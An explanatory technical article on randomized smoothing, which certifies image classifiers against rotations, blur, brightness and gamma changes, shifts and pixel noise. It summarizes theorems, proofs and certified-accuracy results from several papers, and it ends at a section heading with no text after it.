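# Randomized smoothing against rotations, blur, warps and Wasserstein perturbations of inputs

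## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and why is pixel noise not enough for a rotated image?

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a provable guarantee that its answer will stay the same within a stated set of changes to the input. It runs a trained classifier on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives the size of change up to which the label is guaranteed to stay the same. The original version adds random noise to every pixel, and its guarantee covers small changes in pixel values. Later versions use random rotations, blurs, brightness shifts or warps instead. Another version randomizes flows of intensity between neighbouring pixels and gives guarantees in Wasserstein distance, the minimum total of intensity moved times distance moved needed to turn one image into another.

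Randomized smoothing is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier answers wrongly even though a person notices no relevant difference. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) says that researchers have proposed many training schemes against such inputs, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. A proof of robustness rules out stronger attacks too, as long as they use only the changes it covers.

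### The theorem for pixel noise

Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier f, an ordinary network that maps an image to one of several labels, into a smoothed classifier g. Given an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value.

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most likely label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns the same label for every image closer to x than

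R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

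The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Suppose an attacker shifts the image x by a perturbation δ, so that the noisy copies scatter around x + δ. We know only that f gives the top label to a share pA of the copies around x, so the proof has to hold for every f with that property, including the one whose top-label share falls the most after the shift. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics shows that this worst-case f divides pixel space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its top-label share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. In the example above, a shift of 0.32 lowers the share from 0.90 to 0.74, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half, beyond which the label flips.

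The argument holds for every possible f, so it applies to networks of any size and design. Other certified defences of the time did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius R is the best possible, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB has a smoothed version that changes its label. A larger guarantee therefore needs more information about f or a different kind of noise.

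### Estimating the vote, and when to abstain

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated by sampling. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues draws a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) to guess the top label, then draws a new batch of 100,000 and counts how many copies get that label. The count gives a lower confidence bound on pA, a value that the true pA exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) writes as Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1) for k agreeing samples out of n.

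For pB, the procedure uses one minus the lower bound on pA, which is safe because the probabilities of all labels sum to one. The radius then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the lower bound in place of pA. If the bound is at or below one half, the classifier abstains and gives no certificate. This rule is stricter than necessary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that separate bounds on the top two labels can certify some images even when pA is under one half. However, the bounds depend on one another, and earlier attempts incorrectly divided the permitted failure probability between them.

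With more samples, the same proportion of top labels certifies a larger radius. For σ = 0.5 again and α = 0.001, if 90 of 100 copies get the top label, the lower bound on pA is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, almost the ideal value. That precision takes a lot of computing time. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

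Even when all n samples agree, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At 99.9% confidence, this sampling ceiling is 1.5σ for 100 samples, 3.2σ for 10,000 and about 3.8σ for 100,000. Using a thousand times as many samples therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of only about two and a half.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues use a separate test for this, which abstains when the votes for the top two labels are too close. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images at 100 samples and on 1% at 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the exact smoothed classifier's label, but the theorem does not rule out pushing the vote so close to a tie that the sampled version abstains.

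### How large the certified radii are

Three measures of accuracy are common in this field. Benign accuracy is accuracy on unchanged images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies over the whole stated range of changes. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst change in that range, except for a small probability that the sampling fails. Empirical robust accuracy is accuracy under one particular attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst change, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

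On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which destroys detail in the image. The classifier used for radius 0.5 had a benign accuracy of 67%, compared with 44% for the one used for radius 3.0. They trained their base classifiers on noisy images because a network trained without them is unlikely to label noisy copies correctly.

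Better denoising has raised these numbers. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a diffusion model to remove the noise before the base classifier sees the image, and train the classifier on the denoiser's most damaging errors. They report 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so each one changes the result by one percentage point. They also used 10,000 samples per image, which limits the certified radius to 3.2 at their largest noise level, σ = 1.0. At that noise level, an image can be certified at radius 3.0 only if at most three of its samples get a different label.

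### How far a rotation or a brightness change moves an image

Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by 255 grey levels, 100 values by 25 each, or 1,000 values by 8 each. A brightness change adds the same amount to every value in the image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so adding b to each, where b is a fraction of the full range, puts the new image at a distance of b × √150,528, or about 388b, from the original. A change of one grey level out of 255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, gives a distance of 1.5, which already exceeds the radius of 1.0. A brightness shift of a tenth of the range gives 39.

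Rotation has the same effect wherever the picture contains an edge. If a white square 100 pixels wide, centred on a black background, is turned by one degree, its corners move by little more than a pixel, but with the usual interpolation the image moves by roughly 17 in L2 distance. That distance would be smaller with softer edges and larger for a busier picture.

Certifying a distance of 17 under the ceiling of 3.8σ would require σ of at least 4.5, which is noise with a standard deviation several times the full range from black to white. At σ = 1.0, more than half of the answers on benign images were already wrong. No classifier could certify a distance of 194 for two photographs with different labels, because both certificates would cover the same uniform mid-grey image. Every 224 × 224 image lies within 194 of that grey image, since no pixel value differs from mid-grey by more than half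 the range. Brightening a dark photograph by half the range also moves it by 194, so a pixel-distance certificate wide enough to cover that change could not be given to two photographs with different labels.

An L2 ball extends equally in all 150,528 directions, whereas the rotated versions of an image form a single curve, and the angle fixes the position along it. A number (or short vector) that specifies a transformation in this way is called the transformation parameter. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) study what they call semantic transformations, which change a picture but leave its content intact. They note that few parameters govern these transformations, and say that classical smoothing is infeasible for them because the pixel distances are large. The mismatch also affects deterministic verification, which bounds a network's outputs by calculation instead of sampling.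 *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) reports extremely loose bounds when one replaces a semantic change with a pixel ball large enough to contain it.

A recent experiment with pixel noise supports the same conclusion, with reservations. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, compared ordinary noise with noise shaped to follow the differences between an image and its nearest neighbours in the data. In a smile-detection task on face photographs, certified accuracy with ordinary noise fell from 93% at σ = 0.02 to 45% at σ = 0.5, while with shaped noise it stayed at 92%. However, they did not retrain the classifier on noisy images, which puts ordinary noise at a disadvantage, and the two methods certify regions of different shape and size at the same σ. The region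 certified with shaped noise also depends on how the neighbours vary, so it does not give a guarantee such as "any rotation up to ten degrees".

### Do such changes fool classifiers?

A certificate for rotations would be of little use if networks already handled rotations well. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how well networks handle them, using three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. Their strongest attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training.

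| Images | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The attacker needs no knowledge of the network's internals, and ten random tries are often enough to fool it. Cropping at the borders does not explain the losses, because accuracy under the grid attack was even lower (15%) on ImageNet pictures padded with black so that nothing left the frame.

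Robustness to pixel noise did not carry over to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against worst-case pixel perturbations, and it had only 6% accuracy under the grid attack. An MNIST network trained the same way had 1%. Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under the attack greatly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but by less than three percentage points on ImageNet.

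The study also shows that accuracy measured under attack can greatly overstate robustness. Gradient-based search, the standard tool for finding adversarial pixel noise, left the ImageNet network at 63% accuracy, twice its accuracy under grid search. The angles that fool a network lie in scattered intervals, and a search that follows the gradient gets stuck between them. Grid search also misses angles because it tests only those two degrees apart, and only a proof can cover the angles in between.

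Brightness changes can do similar damage. Li and colleagues report that an attacker trying random brightness changes within ±40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

Larger and newer models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop window on ImageNet photographs by a few pixels, as if a camera had turned slightly. For DINOv2, a vision model trained on a very large image collection, a one-pixel move could change the predicted label for about 7% of images, and a move of up to nine pixels could change it for 16%. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), the worst shift of up to six pixels reduced the accuracy of two baseline vision transformers by 14% and 25% in relative terms.

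*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures and measured their average loss of accuracy when the pictures were changed, with no attacker choosing the change. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on one benchmark, while mild "glass blur", which scrambles pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1, and resampling to a different resolution lowered it by up to 34. The loss therefore depends on the kind of change, and how severe a change looks is a poor guide to it.

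### Noise on the angle instead of the pixels

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a heuristic that closely resembles smoothing but guarantees no radius. They classified several copies of each picture under random rotations of up to 15° and small random shifts, and took the majority label. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the grid attack from 31% to 40% for the standard network, and to 56% for a network also trained on the worst of ten random changes.

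Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) supplied the missing theorem in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* by adding Gaussian noise to the transformation parameter instead of the pixels. The smoothed classifier rotates the image by random angles and returns the most frequent label. The formula for R keeps its form, but σ and R are now in degrees, and the radius no longer depends on the number of pixels. With σ = 30°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 38°, whereas pixel noise could cover only a fraction of a degree. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to blur strengths, brightness shifts and other parameters, and fit the random distribution to the transformation. However, the theorem of Fischer and colleagues requires that rotating an image by one angle and then by another give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by their sum, and interpolation error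 on a pixel grid prevents this.

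## How does random blurring, brightening or shifting certify an image against the same change?

Adding 0.1 to every pixel value and then 0.2 gives the same image as adding 0.3 once, as long as nothing rounds or clips the values. Gaussian blurs also combine this way, as do sideways shifts under a stronger idealization, but rotations on a pixel grid do not. The theorem of Fischer and colleagues applies directly to changes that combine this way, so voting over randomly brightened or blurred copies of an image certifies it against the same kind of change.

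### The proof when parameters add

Write T(x, a) for the image x after a transformation with parameter a. The transformation is additive if applying a and then b always gives the same image as applying a + b once:

T(T(x, a), b) = T(x, a + b).

The smoothed classifier draws b from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and returns the label that the base classifier f gives most often to T(x, b). Suppose an attacker applies a and submits T(x, a). The smoothed classifier applies a random b to this image, so f receives T(T(x, a), b), which equals T(x, a + b). Smoothing the attacked image is therefore the same as smoothing the original image with noise centred on a instead of 0.

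For a fixed image, f assigns one label to each parameter value, so it divides the number line into regions, and the pixels no longer matter. The only remaining task is to bound how much the vote can change when the bell curve of the noise shifts by a along that line. Cohen and colleagues solved the same problem for pixel noise, which has 150,528 dimensions instead of one for a standard ImageNet photograph.

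The full proof is in the *Supplementary Material for Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. Take a > 0. At a parameter value z, the ratio of the shifted noise density to the original one is exp(az/σ² − a²/2σ²), which grows steadily with z. The worst-case base classifier gives the top label to the lowest values of z, where the shift removes the most probability. These values run up to σΦ⁻¹(pA), and as with pixel noise, the shift lowers their total probability from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − a/σ). The runner-up does best if it occupies the highest values, and its share then rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + a/σ). The top label stays ahead as long as

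|a| < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For brightness noise with σ = 0.4, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.51, about half the range from black to white.

The proof also covers several parameters at once, each with its own noise level. The certificate then holds when √((a₁/σ₁)² + (a₂/σ₂)² + …) is below ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). For horizontal and vertical shifts with equal noise, the certified region is a disc.

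The argument is not specific to images, and the same supplement applies it to the loudness of recordings. This works because multiplying a waveform by 10^(a/20) changes its volume by a decibels, and decibels add. On 100 recordings of spoken commands, with an allowance for rounding to 16 bits, the median certified change was 1.96 decibels, a factor of about 1.25. Smoothing lowered the number of commands the classifier recognized from 94 to 51.

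### A condition for any noise distribution

Li and colleagues generalize the theorem to transformations whose parameters combine by some rule other than addition, and to noise that is not Gaussian. They call a transformation resolvable if two applications in a row always equal a single one with some other parameter:

T(T(x, a), b) = T(x, r(b)),

where the function r depends on a. It must be one-to-one and differentiable with a non-vanishing derivative, so that one can calculate the distribution of r(b) from that of b. Additive transformations are the case r(b) = a + b. Brightness combined with contrast is resolvable but not additive, because a contrast change also rescales any earlier brightness shift.

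Let q₀ be the density of the noise b, and q₁ the density of r(b), the noise that the attacked image effectively receives. The proof again relies on the worst-case base classifier, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies. Among all sets of parameter values with probability p under q₀, the lemma gives the one with the least probability under q₁. We build this set by adding values in increasing order of the likelihood ratio q₁/q₀ until the set has probability p under q₀. If many values share the same ratio, the last step may add only some of them. Let ξ(p) be the set's probability under q₁.

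If the top label has a share of at least pA on the original image, it has at least ξ(pA) on the attacked one. The labels other than the runner-up have a combined share of at least 1 − pB on the original, and so at least ξ(1 − pB) after the attack, which leaves at most 1 − ξ(1 − pB) for the runner-up. The label cannot change if the first bound exceeds the second, and so the condition of Li and colleagues is

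ξ(pA) + ξ(1 − pB) > 1.

For an additive transformation with Gaussian noise, ξ(p) is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |a|/σ), and the condition reduces to the radius above. Most experiments set pB to 1 − pA, in which case the condition becomes ξ(pA) > ½. To certify a new resolvable transformation, one works out r, chooses a noise distribution and solves this inequality for a.

### Which changes satisfy the rule

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it, with weights that follow a bell curve. The kernel radius is the standard deviation of that curve, in pixels. Blurring twice is the same as blurring once with the convolution of the two curves, which is a bell curve whose variance is the sum of theirs. Squared kernel radii therefore add, which makes the squared radius the natural transformation parameter. For example, a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius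 4 equals a single blur of radius 5.

The proof by Li and colleagues uses continuous curves. Software samples the curve at pixel centres and cuts off its tails, so real blurs satisfy the rule only approximately.

Applying two brightness shifts in a row is the same as applying their sum, as long as pixel values may leave the range from 0 to 1. This no longer holds with clipping. For example, a value of 0.9 raised by 0.3 is clipped to 1, and lowering it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues do not clip, so their certificate covers an attacker who passes the unclipped values straight to the classifier.

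Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, call this setting "idealized" and point out that an attacker usually has only a digital image, with limited precision and range. Saving a 224 × 224 photograph with 8 bits per colour channel rounds each value to the nearest of 256 levels, which moves the image by about 0.44 in L2 distance. The theorem does not allow for any rounding error, even one this small.

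Shifting an image opens a gap at the edge that must be filled. If the gap is filled with black, moving the image one pixel right and then one pixel left leaves a black column on the right, because the original column was lost when it left the frame. The two shifts sum to zero but the image has changed, so shifts with black padding are not additive.

Li and colleagues instead use reflection padding, which fills the gap with a mirror image of the neighbouring pixels, and they state without proof that this makes shifts additive. Taken literally, the claim is false, because a row of pixels with values 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 2, 1, 2, 3 after a shift of one pixel to the right, and 1, 2, 3, 2 after the shift back. Shifts are additive only if both move the frame across one fixed, mirrored extension of the original picture, and a classifier that receives only the shifted picture cannot reconstruct that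 extension. The certificates for shifts therefore depend on a stronger idealization than those for blur and brightness.

A computer can also certify an image against shifts by testing every one, since only finitely many whole-pixel shifts are possible. About 31,000 of them have a length of 100 pixels or less. This method works with any kind of padding.

### Why exponential noise suits blur

For blur, Li and colleagues draw the squared kernel radius from an exponential distribution with rate λ, which has density λe^(−λz) for z ≥ 0 and mean 1/λ. Gaussian noise would not work because half of it lies below zero, and a squared radius cannot be negative.

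The certified radius takes only a few steps. If an attacker first blurs the image by a, the copies that reach the base classifier have squared radii of a + b, which are never below a. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0 for values below a and e^(λa) for all values above it. In the worst case, the top label holds all the values below a, which have probability 1 − e^(−λa), and loses every one of those votes. Its remaining share, pA − 1 + e^(−λa), grows by the factor e^(λa). After the attack the top label has at least

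1 − e^(λa)(1 − pA),

and the runner-up has at most e^(λa)pB. In other words, the attack can multiply the share of the other labels by at most e^(λa). The top label wins as long as e^(λa)(1 − pA + pB) < 1, which gives

a < −ln(1 − pA + pB)/λ.

With λ = 1/10, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified squared radius is −10 ln(0.2) = 16.1, which covers blurs with a kernel radius of up to 4 pixels. Certifying a squared radius of 36 (a kernel radius of 6 pixels) requires pA above 0.986.

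The table compares the radii that Li and colleagues' formulas give for different noise distributions. Each distribution is scaled to a variance of 1, and pB = 1 − pA. A folded Gaussian is the distribution of the absolute value of a normal random variable.

| Noise | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 | pA = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |
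| Folded Gaussian | 1.61 | 3.15 | 4.34 |
| Exponential | 1.61 | 3.91 | 6.21 |

Uniform noise does worst at high confidence because it has hard edges. Each unit of shift pushes the same amount of probability past the edge, and once half of it is past, no certificate is possible, however strong the vote. The Gaussian radius has no such limit, but it grows slowly as confidence rises. Its likelihood ratio is unbounded in the tail, so an attack can make a few wrong labels there much more likely. Exponential noise caps the ratio at e^(λa), so each tenfold reduction in wrong votes adds the same amount to the radius. Laplace noise has the same kind of tail but puts half its probability on negative values. Exponential noise puts none there, and its radius is larger by a factor of √2.

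These figures apply if the base classifier votes equally well under every distribution of the same variance, but it may not. Li and colleagues therefore also tested blur with exponential, uniform and folded Gaussian noise of equal variance. Exponential noise gave the largest average certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

One-sided noise has a drawback when the received image may already be blurred, because a certificate computed on that image covers only further blurring. For brightness, the certificate also covers the original, since a negative shift undoes a positive one. For blur, a similar calculation in the opposite direction shows that the original must have the same label if its squared radius was smaller than the received image's by less than ln(1 + pA − pB)/λ. For λ = 1/10, this limit is at most 6.9, however clear the vote. The accuracies below are unaffected because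 they come from certificates on unchanged test images.

### Certified accuracy for single changes

Li and colleagues certified 500 test images from each collection at 99.9% confidence, using 100,000 random copies of each image. They trained the base classifiers on randomly transformed images, with a penalty for giving different answers to copies of the same image. Blur ranges are squared kernel radii, brightness ranges are fractions of the full pixel range, and shifts are distances in pixels.

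| Change | Images | Range | Certified accuracy | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | MNIST | up to 36 | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| Blur | CIFAR-10 | up to 16 | 63.6% | 76.2% |
| Blur | ImageNet | up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| Brightness | MNIST | ±50% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Brightness | ImageNet | ±40% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Shift | MNIST | up to 8 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
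| Shift | CIFAR-10 | up to 20 | 80.8% | 87.0% |
| Shift | ImageNet | up to 100 | 50.0% | 73.0% |

Brightness is the easiest of these changes to certify. On ImageNet, an undefended model has a benign accuracy of 74.4%. The smoothed classifier's benign accuracy is about two percentage points lower, and its certified accuracy is about two points lower still, because it labels some images correctly but cannot certify them. The noise level has little effect on certified accuracy, which was 70.2% at σ = 0.3 and 67.6% at σ = 0.5. The strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried left an accuracy of 70.4%, so a better proof could barely raise this classifier's certified accuracy.

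Blur reduces accuracy more, and most of the loss comes before certification. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over blurred copies with an average squared radius of 10, so it never relies on the fine detail of a sharp photograph, and its benign accuracy on ImageNet drops to 59.2%. Halving the average blur raises this accuracy to 63.4%, and doubling the blur lowers it to 53.2%.

For shifts on ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 69.2%, which exceeded certified accuracy. Much of the gap arises because certification requires a nearly unanimous vote. With σ = 30, certifying a shift of 100 pixels requires pA to be above Φ(100/30), or 0.9996. At most about 23 of the 100,000 copies can get a different label, and half of the photographs met that standard.

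With σ = 20, certified accuracy was 0%, although benign accuracy was still 70.0%, because the sampling ceiling for 100,000 copies is 3.81σ, or 76 pixels, which is too low. The ceiling rises to 114 pixels with σ = 30, which is just enough. With σ = 40 it is 152 pixels, the required pA drops to 0.994, and certified accuracy rises to 55.4%.

Li and colleagues report a similar zero for blur, with a certified accuracy of 0% at a squared radius of 36 when the rate is 1/5 instead of 1/10. The ceiling does not explain this zero, because it is 44 for 100,000 copies. With 10,000 copies it would be 33, which would explain the zero, but they report using 100,000 for all resolvable transformations.

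Li and colleagues also tested their trained networks by enumerating every shift, without a random vote. Enumeration certified 98.8% of images on MNIST, 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 43.2% on ImageNet. Smoothing certified more images on all three datasets, though its figures depend on the assumption that reflected shifts add.

### Gamma correction, where parameters multiply

Gamma correction is a common brightness adjustment that raises each pixel value to a power γ. A power below 1 brightens the image, a power above 1 darkens it, and a power of 1 leaves it unchanged. Black and white always stay the same, so no value leaves the range or needs clipping. Correcting by γ₁ and then by γ₂ is the same as correcting once by their product, γ₁γ₂.

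Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so one can add Gaussian noise to ln γ and use the additive theorem. The certified range extends by the same factor above and below 1, for example from 1/2 to 2. Muravev and Petiushko instead draw γ directly from a Rayleigh distribution, which takes only positive values and falls below z with probability 1 − exp(−z²/2s²). They choose the scale s so that the median is 1.

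The worst-case argument works as before. If the attacker uses a power γ above 1, the top label keeps a share of at least 1 − (1 − pA)^(1/γ²). If γ is below 1, it keeps at least pA^(1/γ²). Both exceed one half when

√(ln pA / ln ½) < γ < √(ln(1 − pA) / ln ½).

For pA = 0.9, the certified range is 0.39 to 1.82, which extends further towards brightening (a factor of 2.6) than towards darkening (a factor of 1.8). On CIFAR-10, Muravev and Petiushko compared Rayleigh noise with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise on ln γ. Rayleigh noise certified the most images for powers well below 1, but not for every power. Its scale s sets both the centre and the spread, so one cannot keep the median at 1 and widen the noise to cover a larger range.

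With unrounded pixel values and 1,000 copies per image, they certified 81% of CIFAR-10 images for powers between 0.154 and 2.44, and 63% of ImageNet photographs for powers between 0.10 and 2.68. The ImageNet range is the widest that 1,000 copies can certify at 99.9% confidence, so all 1,000 copies of each of those photographs got the correct label.

Muravev and Petiushko also measured how robust their CIFAR-10 classifiers were in practice by changing γ in small steps until the label became wrong. The smoothed classifier was hardly more robust than its base classifier, which they had trained on gamma-corrected images. In this case the robustness came from the training, and smoothing made it provable but required many more queries.

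The guarantee shrinks sharply when the attacked image has 8 bits per colour channel. Because the image is rounded after the first gamma correction, two successive corrections are no longer equivalent to a single one, and on CIFAR-10 the discrepancy reached about 0.2 in L2 distance. Muravev and Petiushko therefore smooth the base classifier with pixel noise, so that it tolerates small pixel errors, and then smooth the result over γ. Each random γ needs its own batch of noisy copies, which limited them to 20 or 40 values of γ per image. Their bound on the rounding error may fail in 10% of cases, so they subtract this and the other failure probabilities, at least 0.11 in total, from pA.

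Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 13% and 20% for powers from 0.71 to 1.33, and to between 18% and 33% for powers from 0.86 to 1.15. The 20% and 33% results are for a permitted failure probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, and the 33% result also uses twice as many values of γ.

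## Why do rotations break the proof, and how can the error be bounded?

Two gamma corrections in a row differ from a single one only because of rounding. Rotation has a larger error because software must redraw the rotated image on the pixel grid, which blurs it slightly. Two rotations in a row therefore do not give the same image as one rotation by the total angle, and the theorem for additive transformations does not apply. Fischer and colleagues still smooth over random angles, but they add a layer of pixel noise to account for the difference. A tighter bound on that difference gives a stronger guarantee.

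### Two turns of 15° and one turn of 30°

To compute a pixel of the rotated image, software turns the pixel's position back by the angle and reads the original image at that point. The point usually falls between four original pixels, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them. If the point lies a fraction u of the way from left to right and a fraction v of the way from bottom to top, the new value is

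(1 − u)(1 − v)p₁ + u(1 − v)p₂ + (1 − u)v p₃ + uv p₄,

where p₁ and p₂ are the bottom left and bottom right pixels, and p₃ and p₄ are the two above them.

The table gives the largest pixel values after rotating a black image anticlockwise about its centre pixel. The image starts with one white pixel, of value 1, immediately to the right of the centre. Positions are in pixels to the right of the centre and pixels above it.

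| Position | One turn of 30° | Two turns of 15° |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| (0, 1) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.04 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.04 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0.01 |

For example, turning position (1, 1) back by 30° gives the point (1.37, 0.37). The white pixel is the bottom left of the four around that point, so its weight is 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40. The second of two turns averages values that were already averages, and the white spreads to more pixels. The L2 distance between the two results, which is the interpolation error, is 0.15. In a photograph, every edge and texture adds to this error. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same angles and note that the two rotated pictures look very similar.

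### What the certificate no longer covers

Interpolation error breaks the proof. Suppose an attacker rotates the original image x by an angle a and submits the result. The smoothed classifier rotates this image again by random angles b, so the base classifier receives images that have been interpolated twice. The proof only covers images made by rotating x once by a + b, so a certificate computed on x does not protect the rotated version.

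The reverse inference fails too. With pixel noise, a certificate for the received image also covers the original, because if the attacker moved the image by less than the radius, the original lies within that radius of the received image. With rotation, turning the received image back does not restore the original. In the example above, a turn of 15° followed by a turn of −15° leaves the white pixel with a value of 0.57. A certificate that the received image keeps its label under every further turn of up to 30° therefore covers this smeared copy, but the original could still have a different label.

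Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A distributional guarantee is a robustness rate measured on clean test images and expected to hold for new images from the same source. If the rate is 60% for rotations of up to 30°, about 60% of new images should get the correct label whatever angle within that range an attacker picks, but there is no way to tell whether a particular image is one of them. An individual guarantee is a certificate, computed for the image received, that this image has the same label as its unknown original, even if it has already been transformed.

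One calculation gives both the distributional and the individual guarantee for pixel noise. For rotations, the other certification methods that Fischer and colleagues survey give only the distributional guarantee, because they start from the clean image. That is enough to compare classifiers before deployment, but a system that must determine whether its answer for a single incoming image is reliable needs an individual guarantee.

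### Absorbing the error with pixel noise

Suppose that the interpolation error is at most E, so that for every attack angle a and random angle b,

‖T(T(x, a), b) − T(x, a + b)‖ ≤ E,

where T(x, a) is again the image x turned by a and redrawn on the grid. The doubly rotated image then lies in a pixel ball of radius E around the singly rotated one, and ordinary pixel noise can certify a ball. Fischer and colleagues use this fact to build the classifier in two layers.

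The inner classifier is the pixel-noise classifier of Cohen and colleagues. If its certified radius at T(x, a + b) is at least E, it must give T(T(x, a), b), the image rotated by a and then by b, the same label as the image rotated once by a + b.

The outer classifier uses the inner classifier as its base classifier and takes a vote over random angles. The additive theorem then applies and gives a certified radius in degrees. A rotated copy counts towards the top label only if the inner classifier certifies it to a radius of at least E. Fischer and colleagues treat an abstention or a smaller radius as a wrong answer.

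Pixel noise alone could not cover even a one-degree rotation. In the two-layer design, it only has to cover the interpolation error, which is about 0.5 on small images and 1 on photographs after some preprocessing.

A bound that holds for every random angle would be hard to compute and needlessly large. Fischer and colleagues instead let it fail for a small share ρ of the random angles, usually 0.1%, and lower the vote accordingly. The certified radius becomes

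(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(pB + ρ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the random angles.

The preparation consists of vignetting and a slight Gaussian blur before classification. Vignetting blackens everything outside a centred circle, because rotating a square image pushes its corners out of the frame and brings in black ones. The blur is meant to reduce interpolation error, most of which lies in fine detail. The table gives the largest error observed with and without these steps.

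| Preparation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and blur | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Blur only | 0.36 | 6.08 | 70.66 |
| Mask only | 2.47 | 2.66 | 9.25 |
| Neither | 2.51 | 18.17 | 75.69 |

They regard errors of up to about 2 as manageable, so the method needs both steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The mask makes no difference to the blurred MNIST digits because their corners are already black. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, complained of "many tricks" and asked for results without them, but the table suggests there would be none to report for photographs.

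### The price of a vote within a vote

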